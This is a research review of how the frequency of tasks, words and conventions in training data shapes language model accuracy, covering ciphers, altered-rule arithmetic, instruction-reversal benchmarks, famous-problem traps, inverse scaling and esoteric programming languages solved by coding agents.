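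GPT-4 was tested on shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and about half with a shift of 13, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. These three shifts are the most common in web text. A shift of 1 is the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people use 13 to hide spoilers online. Complexity can't explain why GPT-4 decoded most sentences with shifts of 1 and 3 but only 2% with a shift of 2.

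The table shows GPT-4's results on five pairs of tasks.

| Task | Common version | Rare version | Common, correct | Rare, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 13 | Shift of 2 | 51% | 2% |
| Write in a secret language | Pig Latin ("frogs" becomes "ogsfray") | Same rules, but with the ending "-uv" | 39% | 13% |
| Form an acronym | First letters | Second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Apply a formula | (9/5)x + 32 | (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
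| Sort words | Alphabetical order | Reverse alphabetical order | 80% | 32% |

Two more pairs test the cipher and the secret language in the opposite direction, which makes seven in all. GPT-4 also did significantly better on the common version in both pairs, while GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference in either.

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so web text contains many worked examples of it. The second takes the same steps but has no special use. But second-letter acronyms and reverse alphabetical order may be somewhat harder than the common versions, so rarity may not explain the whole gap in those rows.

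Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in one order and 80% in the other. Sorting in descending order is therefore not always harder for the model.

McCoy and colleagues estimated how common each task is by searching C4, a public web corpus, for phrases that name it, such as "rot-13" (the usual name for a shift of 13) and "in reverse alphabetical order". They checked the cipher results by hand, partly because ROT2 is also the name of a gene. A shift of 13 was about 60 times as common as a shift of 2, and alphabetical order was about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order.

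These are counts of mentions, and a page can mention a cipher without showing any text written in it. C4 may also differ from GPT-4's training data, which is secret. Either problem might explain why GPT-4 did worse with a shift of 13 than with 1 or 3, although 13 is by far the most common in C4. A model may also learn more from an article that explains a cipher step by step than from a forum post that uses the cipher to hide a spoiler. The counts are good enough to separate very common tasks from very rare ones, but not to rank tasks that are fairly close in frequency.

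The best evidence of a gradual effect comes from variants of Pig Latin, which differ only in the ending they add to words that begin with a vowel. Four of them occur in web text, and GPT-4's accuracy at writing them rose with frequency from 23% to 42%, but its accuracy at translating them back into English did not show the same trend. The Pile contains only 68 mentions of the most common variant and 8 of the least common. Huang and colleagues provide stronger causal evidence because they chose how often to insert their artificial tasks.

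### When the right answer is unlikely text

GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences in a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, but only 13% of sentences made of jumbled words. How natural the message sounds should not affect accuracy, because only one message fits a given cipher text. When GPT-4 reversed the order of words in a list, its accuracy was 97% if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was a jumble.

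McCoy and colleagues also changed one word in each sentence to an unlikely word with a similar spelling. When the correct answer ended with "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". Both models produced the likelier word more often than the correct one. This error is similar to drawing a clock at 10:10 when asked for another time.

The odds model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model decodes the letters imperfectly, so that the cipher text favours "owl" over "own" by only 50 to 1. If "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" at that point in an English sentence, the combined odds are 20 to 1 in favour of "own". A model that decoded the letters reliably would have strong enough evidence to overcome the preference for the likelier word. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why output probability matters most for tasks a model has only partly learned.

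GPT-4's errors on rare ciphers fit this account. With a shift of 13, its answers were an average of 3.4 single-letter insertions, deletions or substitutions away from the correct text. With a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and some answers were famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. With little usable evidence from the cipher text, the model produced text that is common in general.

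The probability of the input usually affected accuracy much less than the probability of the output. Encoding a message with a shift of 13 is the same operation as decoding one, because two shifts of 13 return each letter to where it started. Yet GPT-4 got 51% right when turning cipher text into English and 21% right when turning English into cipher text, evidently because cipher text is a less likely output than English.

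The main exception is a task with no rule to apply, where the input determines which fact the model must recall. When asked for public figures' birthdays, GPT-4 was right 99% of the time for the most frequently mentioned people and 23% of the time for the least mentioned.

### Arithmetic in base 9 and other changed rules

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 familiar tasks, each with one usual assumption changed. The changed tasks included chess with the knights and bishops swapped, guitar chords in unusual tunings, and addition in bases other than 10.

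In base 9, a column carries over when it reaches 9 instead of 10. In 35 + 48, 5 and 8 add up to one nine and four units, so the last digit is 4 and 1 carries over. The next column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84, while in base 10 it would be 83.

A model that answers 83 may have ignored the instruction. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked an easier question about each changed rule, such as which number follows a given number in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks. Even so, all four models did consistently worse under the changed rules, and on some arithmetic their accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They still scored above chance on most of the tasks.

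Difficulty alone could not plausibly explain a fall in performance to almost nothing in base 9, which is not that much harder than base 10. The changed tasks may be somewhat harder, though. For example, base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average.

### Whether frequency explains the effect of defaults

McCoy and colleagues regard these results as a special case of the effect of task frequency. They argue that the default version of a task is normally the most common one, and that frequency also matters when there is no default, as with linear formulas. Wu and colleagues ask why some departures from the default are harder than others. They find that it matters both how common the new rule is and how similar it is to the old one.

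The results for different number bases separate these two explanations. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but programmers often use bases 8 and 16. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, which suggests that commonness matters more than closeness to base 10. Wu and colleagues had no corpus counts, but base 16 almost certainly appears more often in training data than base 11.

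Results on guitar tunings give some support to the idea that models do better on variants that are similar to the usual task. GPT-4 did best in drop-D, a popular alternative to the standard tuning. Among the other altered tunings for guitar and ukulele, accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one. However, a model could show this pattern without understanding tunings, because a memorised chord shape needs fewer corrections when the strings have barely changed.

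Frequency alone also doesn't determine what kind of error a model makes. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write code that draws objects upside down or on their side. It often correctly turned a line but left a house or penguin in the same picture upright, which looks like default substitution. With a cake or a unicorn, it struggled to draw anything recognisable, which looks more like a lack of skill. Both versions of the task are rare, but a user might not notice the mistake with the penguin, because it is well drawn apart from its orientation.

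McCoy and colleagues are therefore right that frequency covers more cases, but, as with clocks, counting how often the rare version appears leaves out how often the competing common version does. To tell whether a model that fails at base-9 addition is defaulting to base 10 or lacks the skill, it would help to know how many of its wrong answers are the correct base-10 sums.

### What carries over to the unfamiliar version

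Wu and colleagues also found that models that scored higher on the default version of a task usually scored higher on the changed version. Scores on the two versions also moved together as questions within a task got harder. For example, GPT-4's accuracy at addition fell in every base as the numbers got longer. If the scores came entirely from memorised answers, we would have little reason to expect them to rise and fall together, so the models probably have some skill that carries over between versions.

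That skill doesn't account for all of their performance. Accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in the other bases as the numbers got longer, which suggests that familiarity helps with base 10 specifically. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 solved examples narrowed the gap between bases but did not close it, and by 16, each extra example was adding little.

A correlation across four models is also weak evidence, and this one had exceptions. On a task about compass directions, GPT-4 scored highest under the usual rules but lost the most when the directions changed. PaLM-2 scored lower under the usual rules but lost the least, and it did better than usual when north and south were swapped. Wu and colleagues suggest that this swap is less strange than it sounds, because some programming libraries measure vertical position downward from the top.

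### What reasoning models changed

Most of these tests asked for an answer immediately or after a short explanation. By contrast, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released as a preview in September 2024, to work through problems at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1 on five of the original task pairs.

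With o1, the gap between common and rare versions nearly disappeared. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4. Much of GPT-4's failure on rare versions was therefore not an inevitable result of too few training examples. A model that can break the task into small steps can replace a rare operation with a series of common ones, such as finding the second letter of one word at a time.

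Scores near 100% can hide a difference between common and rare task variants, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. In the new sorting test, every word began with "i", so the model had to compare later letters. o1 did substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the cipher test, they compared a common shift of 13 with a rarer shift of 12. o1 did about equally well on both when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence, but it did better on the common shift when the message was less likely.

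Output probability still had a large effect by itself. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users but reported its length in tokens. For ciphers and acronyms, o1 used far more tokens on the rare version than on the common one, even though accuracy was almost the same. For the other three tasks, it used about the same number on both. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss this difference, and o1 might make more errors on the rare ciphers and acronyms if it had less time to think.

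Current models are much stronger than o1, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to how current models would perform. The method is more likely than the numbers to apply to them, because o1's results show that a capable model's score on a rare task isn't very informative unless the task is difficult.

A later study of written-out reasoning, *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025), makes similar changes to tasks. It puts arithmetic problems into base 2, lengthens the numbers or turns them into decimals, and has models count less common things. But it combines all the altered versions of a task into a single "long-tail" set. Longer numbers take more work even when they are familiar, so a lower score on the combined set could partly reflect that extra work rather than rarity.

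### Rare words are not the same as rare tasks

The formula (7/5)x + 31 contains only common symbols, but applying it is a rare task. Conversely, a familiar maths problem can use unfamiliar words.

*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. et al., 2026) tested the effect of wording on maths problems. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each problem ten times with more common words and ten times with rarer ones. The researchers then chose the versions with the highest and lowest average word frequency and kept only those that three people agreed had the same meaning as the original, which left 738 problems.

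| Model | Maths, rarer words | Maths, commoner words | Common sense, rarer words | Common sense, commoner words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% | 70.4% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 88.8% | 75.3% | 77.0% |

The gain was about 8 points for maths and 2 for common-sense questions. Frequency may not explain all of it, because Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for "simpler" words in one set of paraphrases and "more complex" words in the other. On a standard readability scale, the rarer versions of the maths problems were about two school grades harder. Lu and colleagues report only weak correlations between frequency and their measures of complexity, but a test using equally simple paraphrases would be more convincing.

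More common wording also improved DeepSeek-V3's translations from English into 99 of 100 languages, as measured by BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. This result is harder to interpret because the references were written for the original sentences, so a faithful translation of an odd paraphrase may score badly for using different words.

The words in a training corpus can also help predict which tests a model will do well on. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on different corpora and measured how well each corpus matched a test's vocabulary:

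mismatch = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w),

where Q(w) is word w's share of the words in the test and P(w) is its share of the words in the corpus. A word that makes up one in 1,024 words of the corpus contributes 10 bits, weighted by its share of the test, and a word twice as common contributes 9. For models with 3.4 billion parameters, this measure correctly ranked three corpora by accuracy on all eight tests shown in the main comparison.

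Kim and colleagues then selected documents from a single corpus to match the words in seven tests. Accuracy on those tests rose by about 14 points per bit of reduced mismatch, while four other tests showed no such trend. But documents that share a test's vocabulary often cover the same subject, so the models may have benefited more from relevant content than from familiar words.

### Rare words in grammatical sentences

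*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of word frequency. For each of 67 grammatical patterns from an existing test, it has separate sets of sentences with common, rare and very rare words. Each test item pairs a correct sentence with a slightly different incorrect one, and the model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. The typical content word in the very rare set is about 160 times less frequent than the typical one in the common set, according to general estimates of English usage.

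Every model assigned lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words, but accuracy fell only slightly. Across seven models with about 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, accuracy was 0.6 to 2.6 points lower on the very rare set than on the common set. That is at most about 1.2 points for each tenfold drop in frequency, compared with 6 to 10 points for CLIP's image classification. Larger models were not consistently less affected.

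This is probably because the rare words usually appear in both sentences of a pair, so they lower both probabilities and barely change the comparison between them. But in the cipher test, the model had to produce "owl" rather than the much more common "own". Rare words seem to reduce accuracy most when a common word could take their place.

How common the word pairings were also mattered little. White and Arase looked up linked words, such as a verb and its object, in a large collection of American English. The collection lacked 18% of the pairs in the common set and 86% of those in the very rare set, yet average accuracy on the grammar test fell by only 1.5 points.

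Some patterns were much more sensitive to rare words. To reject "Splicers weren't flounced", a model must have learned that "flounce" doesn't normally take an object. When White and Arase asked models directly whether such passive sentences were acceptable, average accuracy was about 15 points lower with very rare verbs. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement, which is usually visible in the word endings, dropped little and sometimes improved. As with birthdays and ciphers, rarity does more harm when the task depends on information about the particular item than when the model can apply a general rule.

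People had trouble with some of the same sentences. On patterns where the models' scores had dropped, three native speakers could not decide on 16% of pairs with common words and 33% of pairs with very rare ones. When White and Arase kept only the pairs that at least two speakers had judged as intended, the models' drop on these patterns shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2, so unclear sentences account for part of it.

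Small models trained on little text are much more sensitive to rare words. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested models of about 150 million parameters trained on 10 million or 100 million words. It counted how often each test word appeared in the training text, and some appeared only once. One task checks whether a model prefers a sentence that uses a word sensibly to a version with another word swapped in, such as one about a boat sleeping on a mat. Accuracy on this task was 32 points lower for rare words than for common ones in the models trained on 10 million words, and 29 points lower in those trained on 100 million.

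The models trained on more text also handled a word better when it occurred the same number of times in both collections. The word's share of the larger collection was only a tenth of its share of the smaller one, so a ranking based on share alone would predict the opposite. A model trained on more text may interpret the surrounding sentence better and learn more about a new word from each appearance.

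## Instructions that contradict trained habits

A model may fail to follow an instruction that uses ordinary words and sets an easy task, because post-training rewarded the opposite behavior. For example, a model asked to get a sum wrong on purpose may still give the right answer. Any model that can do the sum can also give a wrong answer, but graders in post-training nearly always preferred the right one.

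How often something appears in pretraining data is a poor guide to whether a model will follow an instruction that contradicts a trained habit. Misspellings, wrong answers and code without comments are common on the web, and therefore in pretraining data, but they are much less common in the examples developers use for post-training. If a model keeps commenting its code after a user has told it not to, the reason is probably a shortage of uncommented code in its post-training data, which the leading developers seldom publish.

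Other habits start in pretraining. A famous riddle appears online many times with the same solution, so a model may give that solution even when the user has changed the riddle.

### Reversing the conventions of post-training

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists the conventions that annotators follow when they write example answers for fine-tuning, then tests models with requests that reverse them. The test has 1,012 items, half in English and half in Chinese. One item contains five easy questions, such as the capital of Japan and the product of 9 and 3, with an instruction to get only one of them right. Doubao-1.6-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, answered all five correctly.

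The table lists the eight types of request and gives the English scores of two versions of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. One version reasons at length before it answers.

| What the model has to do | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Point out that a question is faulty, for example because every option is wrong | 35% | 6% |
| Include deliberate typos or other flaws | 36% | 57% |
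| Write code without comments | 85% | 80% |
| Avoid the usual formatting, such as lists or paragraph breaks | 22% | 58% |
| Get a set number of answers wrong | 22% | 58% |
| Answer a simple question that looks like a classic problem | 47% | 40% |
| Follow only the last of several changing instructions | 59% | 65% |
| Answer from a text that contradicts known facts | 52% | 69% |
| All items | 40% | 54% |

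AI judges scored the answers and agreed with human experts 98% of the time after tuning. Some items are still debatable. One asked for 23 high-protein foods without bullet points, and the judges failed an answer that used a numbered list.

Of the 22 models tested, OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 76% in English and 77% in Chinese. A smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning scored lowest, with 30% and 31%. Skill at following ordinary instructions did not reliably predict a model's score. For example, Qwen3-235B without reasoning ranked fifth on IFEval, an older test of conventional instructions, but fifteenth on this test.

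Reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's overall score but made the model much worse at spotting faulty questions, in both Chinese and English. Reasoning models get much of their training on problems that have a right answer, so they may learn to always give an answer. Claude 4 Opus seemed to do this on a question about a cup that weighs 150 grams when full of water and 100 grams after someone pours out two thirds of the water. It correctly worked out that the empty cup weighs 75 grams, saw that the options were 25, 35, 45 and 55, and chose 45.

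### Whether post-training is the cause

The two versions of Qwen3-235B have the same pretraining, so frequency in the pretraining data would predict the same score for both. The gap between their scores must come from later training or from the reasoning itself.

Zhang and colleagues go further and blame fine-tuning for the failures in general. They point to the low scores of fine-tuned models that don't reason, but o3 and the other high scorers were also post-trained. Zhang and colleagues also didn't count how often each convention appears in any model's fine-tuning data. A more direct test would fine-tune two copies of a model on data that differ in only one respect, such as how many answers use lists.

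Some of their items also contradict habits that probably come from pretraining. In one, a passage credits *The Hound of the Baskervilles* to H. G. Wells, and the model is asked who wrote it according to the passage. The model could have learned the competing answer, Arthur Conan Doyle, from ordinary web pages.

Lack of ability explains few of the failures. When five models answered each item 32 times and only the best answer counted, four of them scored about 90% or more, so they could usually produce the requested output. These scores don't show that the models are reliable, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 97% of the time.

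Outsiders who can't count the post-training examples can still observe the habit. *ReFormBench* (2026) records how each model formats an answer when the prompt doesn't specify a format, then uses that answer to decide which formatting to ask the model to change. This resembles Cazzaniga's prompt that gave no time for the clocks, and it measures each model's default instead of assuming that all models share one.

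Further training can replace a habit, though perhaps only for familiar wording. In *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025) gave models contradictory facts and rules. The models were supposed to stop and answer "false" to every question, which GPT-4o did for 56% of them. In other cases it often identified the contradiction but kept deducing as if it weren't there. The expected answer is partly a convention, since a model told that A is true and that A implies B has some reason to conclude B.

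After four stages of extra training, two much smaller models handled every contradiction in the held-out test correctly. But after only two stages, a model could score 100% on the original rules and 33% on the same rules in a logically equivalent form.

### Scores of later models

ByteDance, whose researchers helped create *Inverse IFEval*, has since run it on newer models. The company's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports scores of 78.9% for GPT-5 and 80.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 72.3% for GPT-5.2, 72.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 79.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

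GPT-5.2 scored almost 7 points lower than GPT-5. Two models appear in both reports, and their scores changed by only about a point between reports, so random variation is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.9%, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, OpenAI's score on a February 2025 mathematics competition rose from 88% to 100%. All these models are older than the current leaders, but their scores show that a developer can greatly improve a model's mathematics without improving its response to unconventional requests.

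### Famous problems with one condition changed

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning often hurts performance when a problem closely resembles a famous one. Their test, ReasoningTrap, has 84 altered mathematics problems, along with 80 altered puzzles based on ten well-known ideas. Each change makes the usual solution wrong or unnecessary.

One puzzle alters Fibonacci's rabbits. In the original, a newborn pair takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month. The number of pairs in successive months is 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, which reaches 144 in the twelfth month. In the altered version the rabbits are permanently infertile, so a single pair would still be a single pair after a year. A reasoning model can get from that condition to the usual answer as follows:

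1. It reads that the rabbits are permanently infertile.
2. It rejects the literal meaning because the puzzle would then be trivial.
3. It decides that the phrase must mean "temporarily infertile", which fits the newborn rabbits in the original.
4. It applies the Fibonacci rule and arrives at 144 pairs instead of one.

Jang and colleagues call this kind of error, in which a model keeps reinterpreting a plain condition, interpretation overload. In a second kind, input distrust, a model responds as if the user has made a mistake. For example, one prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and the model treated the statement as a typo. In the third kind, partial instruction attention, a model uses only some of the conditions, usually the last or most prominent ones.

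They then tried three hints based on these patterns, telling the model that the problem contained no typos and that it must follow the instructions as written. On altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the hints raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 30% to between 36% and 43%. With only 34 such problems, gains of this size are uncertain. Even with the best hint, the model scored far below the 73% it reached on the original problems without a hint.

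The table shows accuracy on the altered puzzles. The first four rows compare two modes of the same model, and the last two compare related models. All of the models were asked to think step by step, so "without" means without the long reasoning that some models learn in post-training.

| Model | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 38% |
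| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30% | 38% |

The Qwen3-32B result is the most informative because the same model can answer with or without long reasoning. It solved far fewer puzzles with long reasoning, even though an AI judge found signs that it had understood the altered condition in 96% of those answers, compared with 84% of its answers without long reasoning. Misreading therefore can't explain much of the drop. The model presumably learned the original puzzle's solution in pretraining, but whether it used that solution depended on a mode of answering that came from post-training.

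When the researchers cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its accuracy on altered AIME problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 73% to 29%, which shows that the habit helps on the original problems. Longer reasoning can also help on altered problems. OpenAI's o4-mini did better on them at medium or high effort than at low effort.

The mathematics scores should be treated with caution because some of the reference answers are wrong. One sample problem asks for the solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the answer key gives 3 and −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answered 3 would be marked wrong. Another asks for the smallest positive value of a fraction made from the digits 1 to 9, and the key gives 1/36 although 1/84 is possible. The paper includes only six mathematics samples, and these are two of them. A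 stronger model could lose more points to such errors, so the puzzles, whose answers are mostly obvious, are better evidence.

### Football with the scoring reversed

ReasoningTrap's problems resemble well-known ones, so the model can repeat a famous solution. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tested rules that contradict everyday expectations without imitating a well-known problem. Two teams take five penalty shots each, and the model names the winner after reading a commentary. In one version, a team gets a point for each miss. If Team A hits three and misses two, while Team B hits one and misses four, Team B wins 4–2.

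| Group of models | Usual rules | Points for misses | Lowest score wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cheaper models | 98.8% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
| Seven more expensive models | 93.7% | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Two reasoning models | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models date from 2024 to mid-2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the cheaper ones, also made no mistakes under any of the rules, so this test is probably too easy to distinguish between current models.

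The two altered rules in the table always produce the same winner, because each team takes five shots and the team with the most misses has the fewest hits. Both rules reverse the usual result, but on average only the first caused a clear drop. The conflict with everyday football therefore can't be the whole explanation. Counting misses as points may simply be harder for the models.

Albright and colleagues warn that the errors may be due to chance. They found that models were often less certain when they answered wrongly, but this lower certainty doesn't show a bias toward the usual rules. As with base-9 sums, it would help to know how many wrong answers fit the usual rules.

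Solved examples didn't help either. With three in the prompt, average accuracy fell from 91% to 78% when misses scored points and from 96% to 85% under the usual rules, so the examples seem to have hurt performance in general.

DeepSeek R1 made no mistakes on the shoot-out task with strange scoring when given no examples, although an R1 model solved only about half of the ReasoningTrap puzzles. The difference is probably due to the tasks. The shoot-out rules specify exactly what to count, so careful reasoning leads to the right answer, while an altered Fibonacci puzzle triggers a longer solution that the model learned in training.

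### Whether larger models do better

In 2022, a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe eleven of them in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). In one, models were told to change the ending of a well-known saying. When told to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy", larger models were more likely than smaller ones to write "fonder", evidently because they had memorised the saying better and the instruction didn't override it.

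Jason Wei, Najoung Kim and colleagues later tested models of up to 540 billion parameters in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022). On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell as models grew and then rose again in the largest model, while on four it kept falling.

The odds model from the start of the report can produce such a curve. The numbers below are invented.

| Model | Prior odds of "heavy" against "fonder" | Strength of the instruction | Success |
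|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 to 10 | 5 | 33% |
| Medium | 1 to 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| Large | 1 to 10,000 | 100,000 | 91% |

Memorisation improves faster than instruction-following between the small and medium models, but more slowly between the medium and large ones. Post-training can also strengthen an instruction's effect without making the model larger, so size alone doesn't determine whether the model follows it.

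More recent comparisons of larger and smaller models are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models tended to do better on *Inverse IFEval*, but Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B scored about the same on the altered puzzles. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on counterfactual questions about policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 73.5% of the harder counter-intuitive cases right, compared with 64.8% for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence that the larger model relied more on its expectations, because the models overall did about as well on the counter-intuitive cases (69%) as on the obvious ones (68%).

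Inverse scaling is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models learn rarer tasks, because the small models in their experiments lacked the skill. A model that writes "fonder" when asked to misquote the proverb may understand the request, but it has also learned a strong competing answer. Extra capacity can strengthen both that understanding and the competing answer, so a larger model could be better at decoding a rare cipher but worse at misquoting a proverb.

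## Unfamiliar programming languages, with and without tools

Programming languages allow an unusually well-controlled test of whether rarity limits what a model can do. Any general-purpose language can express any algorithm, so researchers can ask a model to solve the same problem in different languages and run its answers to see whether they work. Esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes, puzzles or experiments, are an extreme case because hardly anyone writes programs in them, though in principle they can do everything Python can.

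Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, tested models on five of these languages:

- **Brainfuck** has eight one-character commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the number in each.
- **Whitespace** programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- **Befunge-98** programs sit on a grid, and execution can travel in any of four directions.
- **Unlambda** does everything by applying functions to other functions.
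- **Shakespeare** programs look like plays, in which the characters set one another's values through dialogue.

### Repository counts as a measure of rarity

Sharma and Chopra could not see the training data of commercial models, so they counted the public repositories tagged with each language's name on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Python had 684,596. The last column of the table gives the best result any model achieved in their tests.

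| Language | Tagged repositories | Times fewer than Python | Best result, out of 80 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 340 | 5 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 5,500 | 0 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 8,000 | 9 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 27,000 | 1 |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 62,000 | 2 |

Estimates of how much rarer these languages are than Python depend heavily on what is counted, although Sharma and Chopra argue that repository tags undercount every language to the same degree, which would make the ratios reliable. An earlier abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* put the gap at 1,000 to 100,000 times. A later count of files by extension put Brainfuck at about 100,000 times rarer than Python and Shakespeare at about ten million times rarer. One likely reason for the difference is that a repository tagged "brainfuck" may contain an interpreter written in C and almost no Brainfuck code.

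Both methods rank Brainfuck as the most common of these languages and Shakespeare as the rarest. All five are very rare by these counts, but the counts are too rough to show how accuracy changes with frequency.

### Programs written from documentation

The 80 problems range from printing a fixed message to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, with 20 at each of four levels of difficulty. A program counts as correct only if it produces exactly the right output on six tests. The best of the five models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, the highest score was 11%, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, and no model solved anything above the easiest level.

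Sharma and Chopra tried five prompting strategies. The simplest gave the model the language's documentation and the problem, and another added three solved examples. The other three let the model revise its program up to five times after seeing the interpreter's output. One of these used a single model, one added a second model that gave advice, and one used separate models for planning, coding and criticism.

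They report that the solved examples added 0.8 percentage points on average, which was not statistically significant. Their results table implies a gain of only 0.25 points, since the models solved 26 of 2,000 attempts without the examples and 31 of 2,000 with them. But the documentation already included short sample programs, so this comparison measures only the value of adding a few more examples.

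Examples can help more when the new language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a terse relative of Python, from 17% to 31%.

Retrying didn't help much either. Eight independent attempts raised GPT-5.4's score in Befunge-98 from 5% to 9%. It would have solved about 34% if every attempt at every problem had a separate 5% chance of success, so most of its failures were consistent rather than bad luck on a single try.

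Interpreter output helped GPT-5.4 more, raising its score from two problems to five in Brainfuck and from two to nine in Befunge-98. Adding advice from a second model to the raw output brought no further improvement.

### Two kinds of failure

GPT-5.4's errors differed by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the interpreter rejected only 15% to 20% of its programs as invalid, while 35% to 60% ran but gave the wrong output. These programs often used a sensible algorithm but pointed to the wrong memory cell in Brainfuck or sent execution the wrong way across the grid in Befunge-98. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its programs were invalid.

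Sharma and Chopra attribute this split to scarcity. They say models haven't learned the grammar of the rarest languages, and know the grammar of the less rare ones but can't yet express an algorithm in it. The counts don't fully support this, because Befunge-98 has fewer tagged repositories than Whitespace. The project page for the first version of *EsoLang-Bench* also gives a different breakdown, with 59% of Shakespeare failures occurring at runtime.

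A trained habit may explain models' failures in Whitespace as much as the language's rarity does. Even when the prompt told models to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks, they typically added code-block markers or a sentence of English, and any visible character made the program invalid. Some models similarly keep adding comments to code after a user has told them not to.

### The same problems with a workspace

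*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) gave the same problems to coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands. The study left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem. After each submission, it received the number of hidden tests passed, out of six, but not the contents of the tests.

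The table shows how many problems each agent solved in each language.

| Agent | Brainfuck | Whitespace | Befunge-98 | Shakespeare | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 80 | 64 | 70 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 80 | 64 | 56 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 71 | 11 | 17 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 65 | 4 | 6 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 25 | 5 | 2 | 11.3% |
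| Average | 28 | 67 | 38 | 39 | 53.5% |

Both studies tested GPT-5.4. In the earlier study, it solved only 5% of the problems in these four languages, even counting its best strategy in each language. The languages were just as rare in June, so their rarity had not limited the model to that score.

Feedback alone doesn't explain the rise. In the earlier study, models that revised their programs saw the input, expected output and actual output of every test, which was more feedback than models got from the hidden submissions in June. But the models in the earlier study could revise only five times, had no files to build on and couldn't run code in another language.

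Access to tools does not guarantee a high score either. The project page for the first version of *EsoLang-Bench* lists a score of only 13.8% in Brainfuck for OpenAI's coding agent Codex with an interpreter. In June, GPT-5.4 running inside Codex solved 98.8%, though the setup differed and the earlier test may have used another model.

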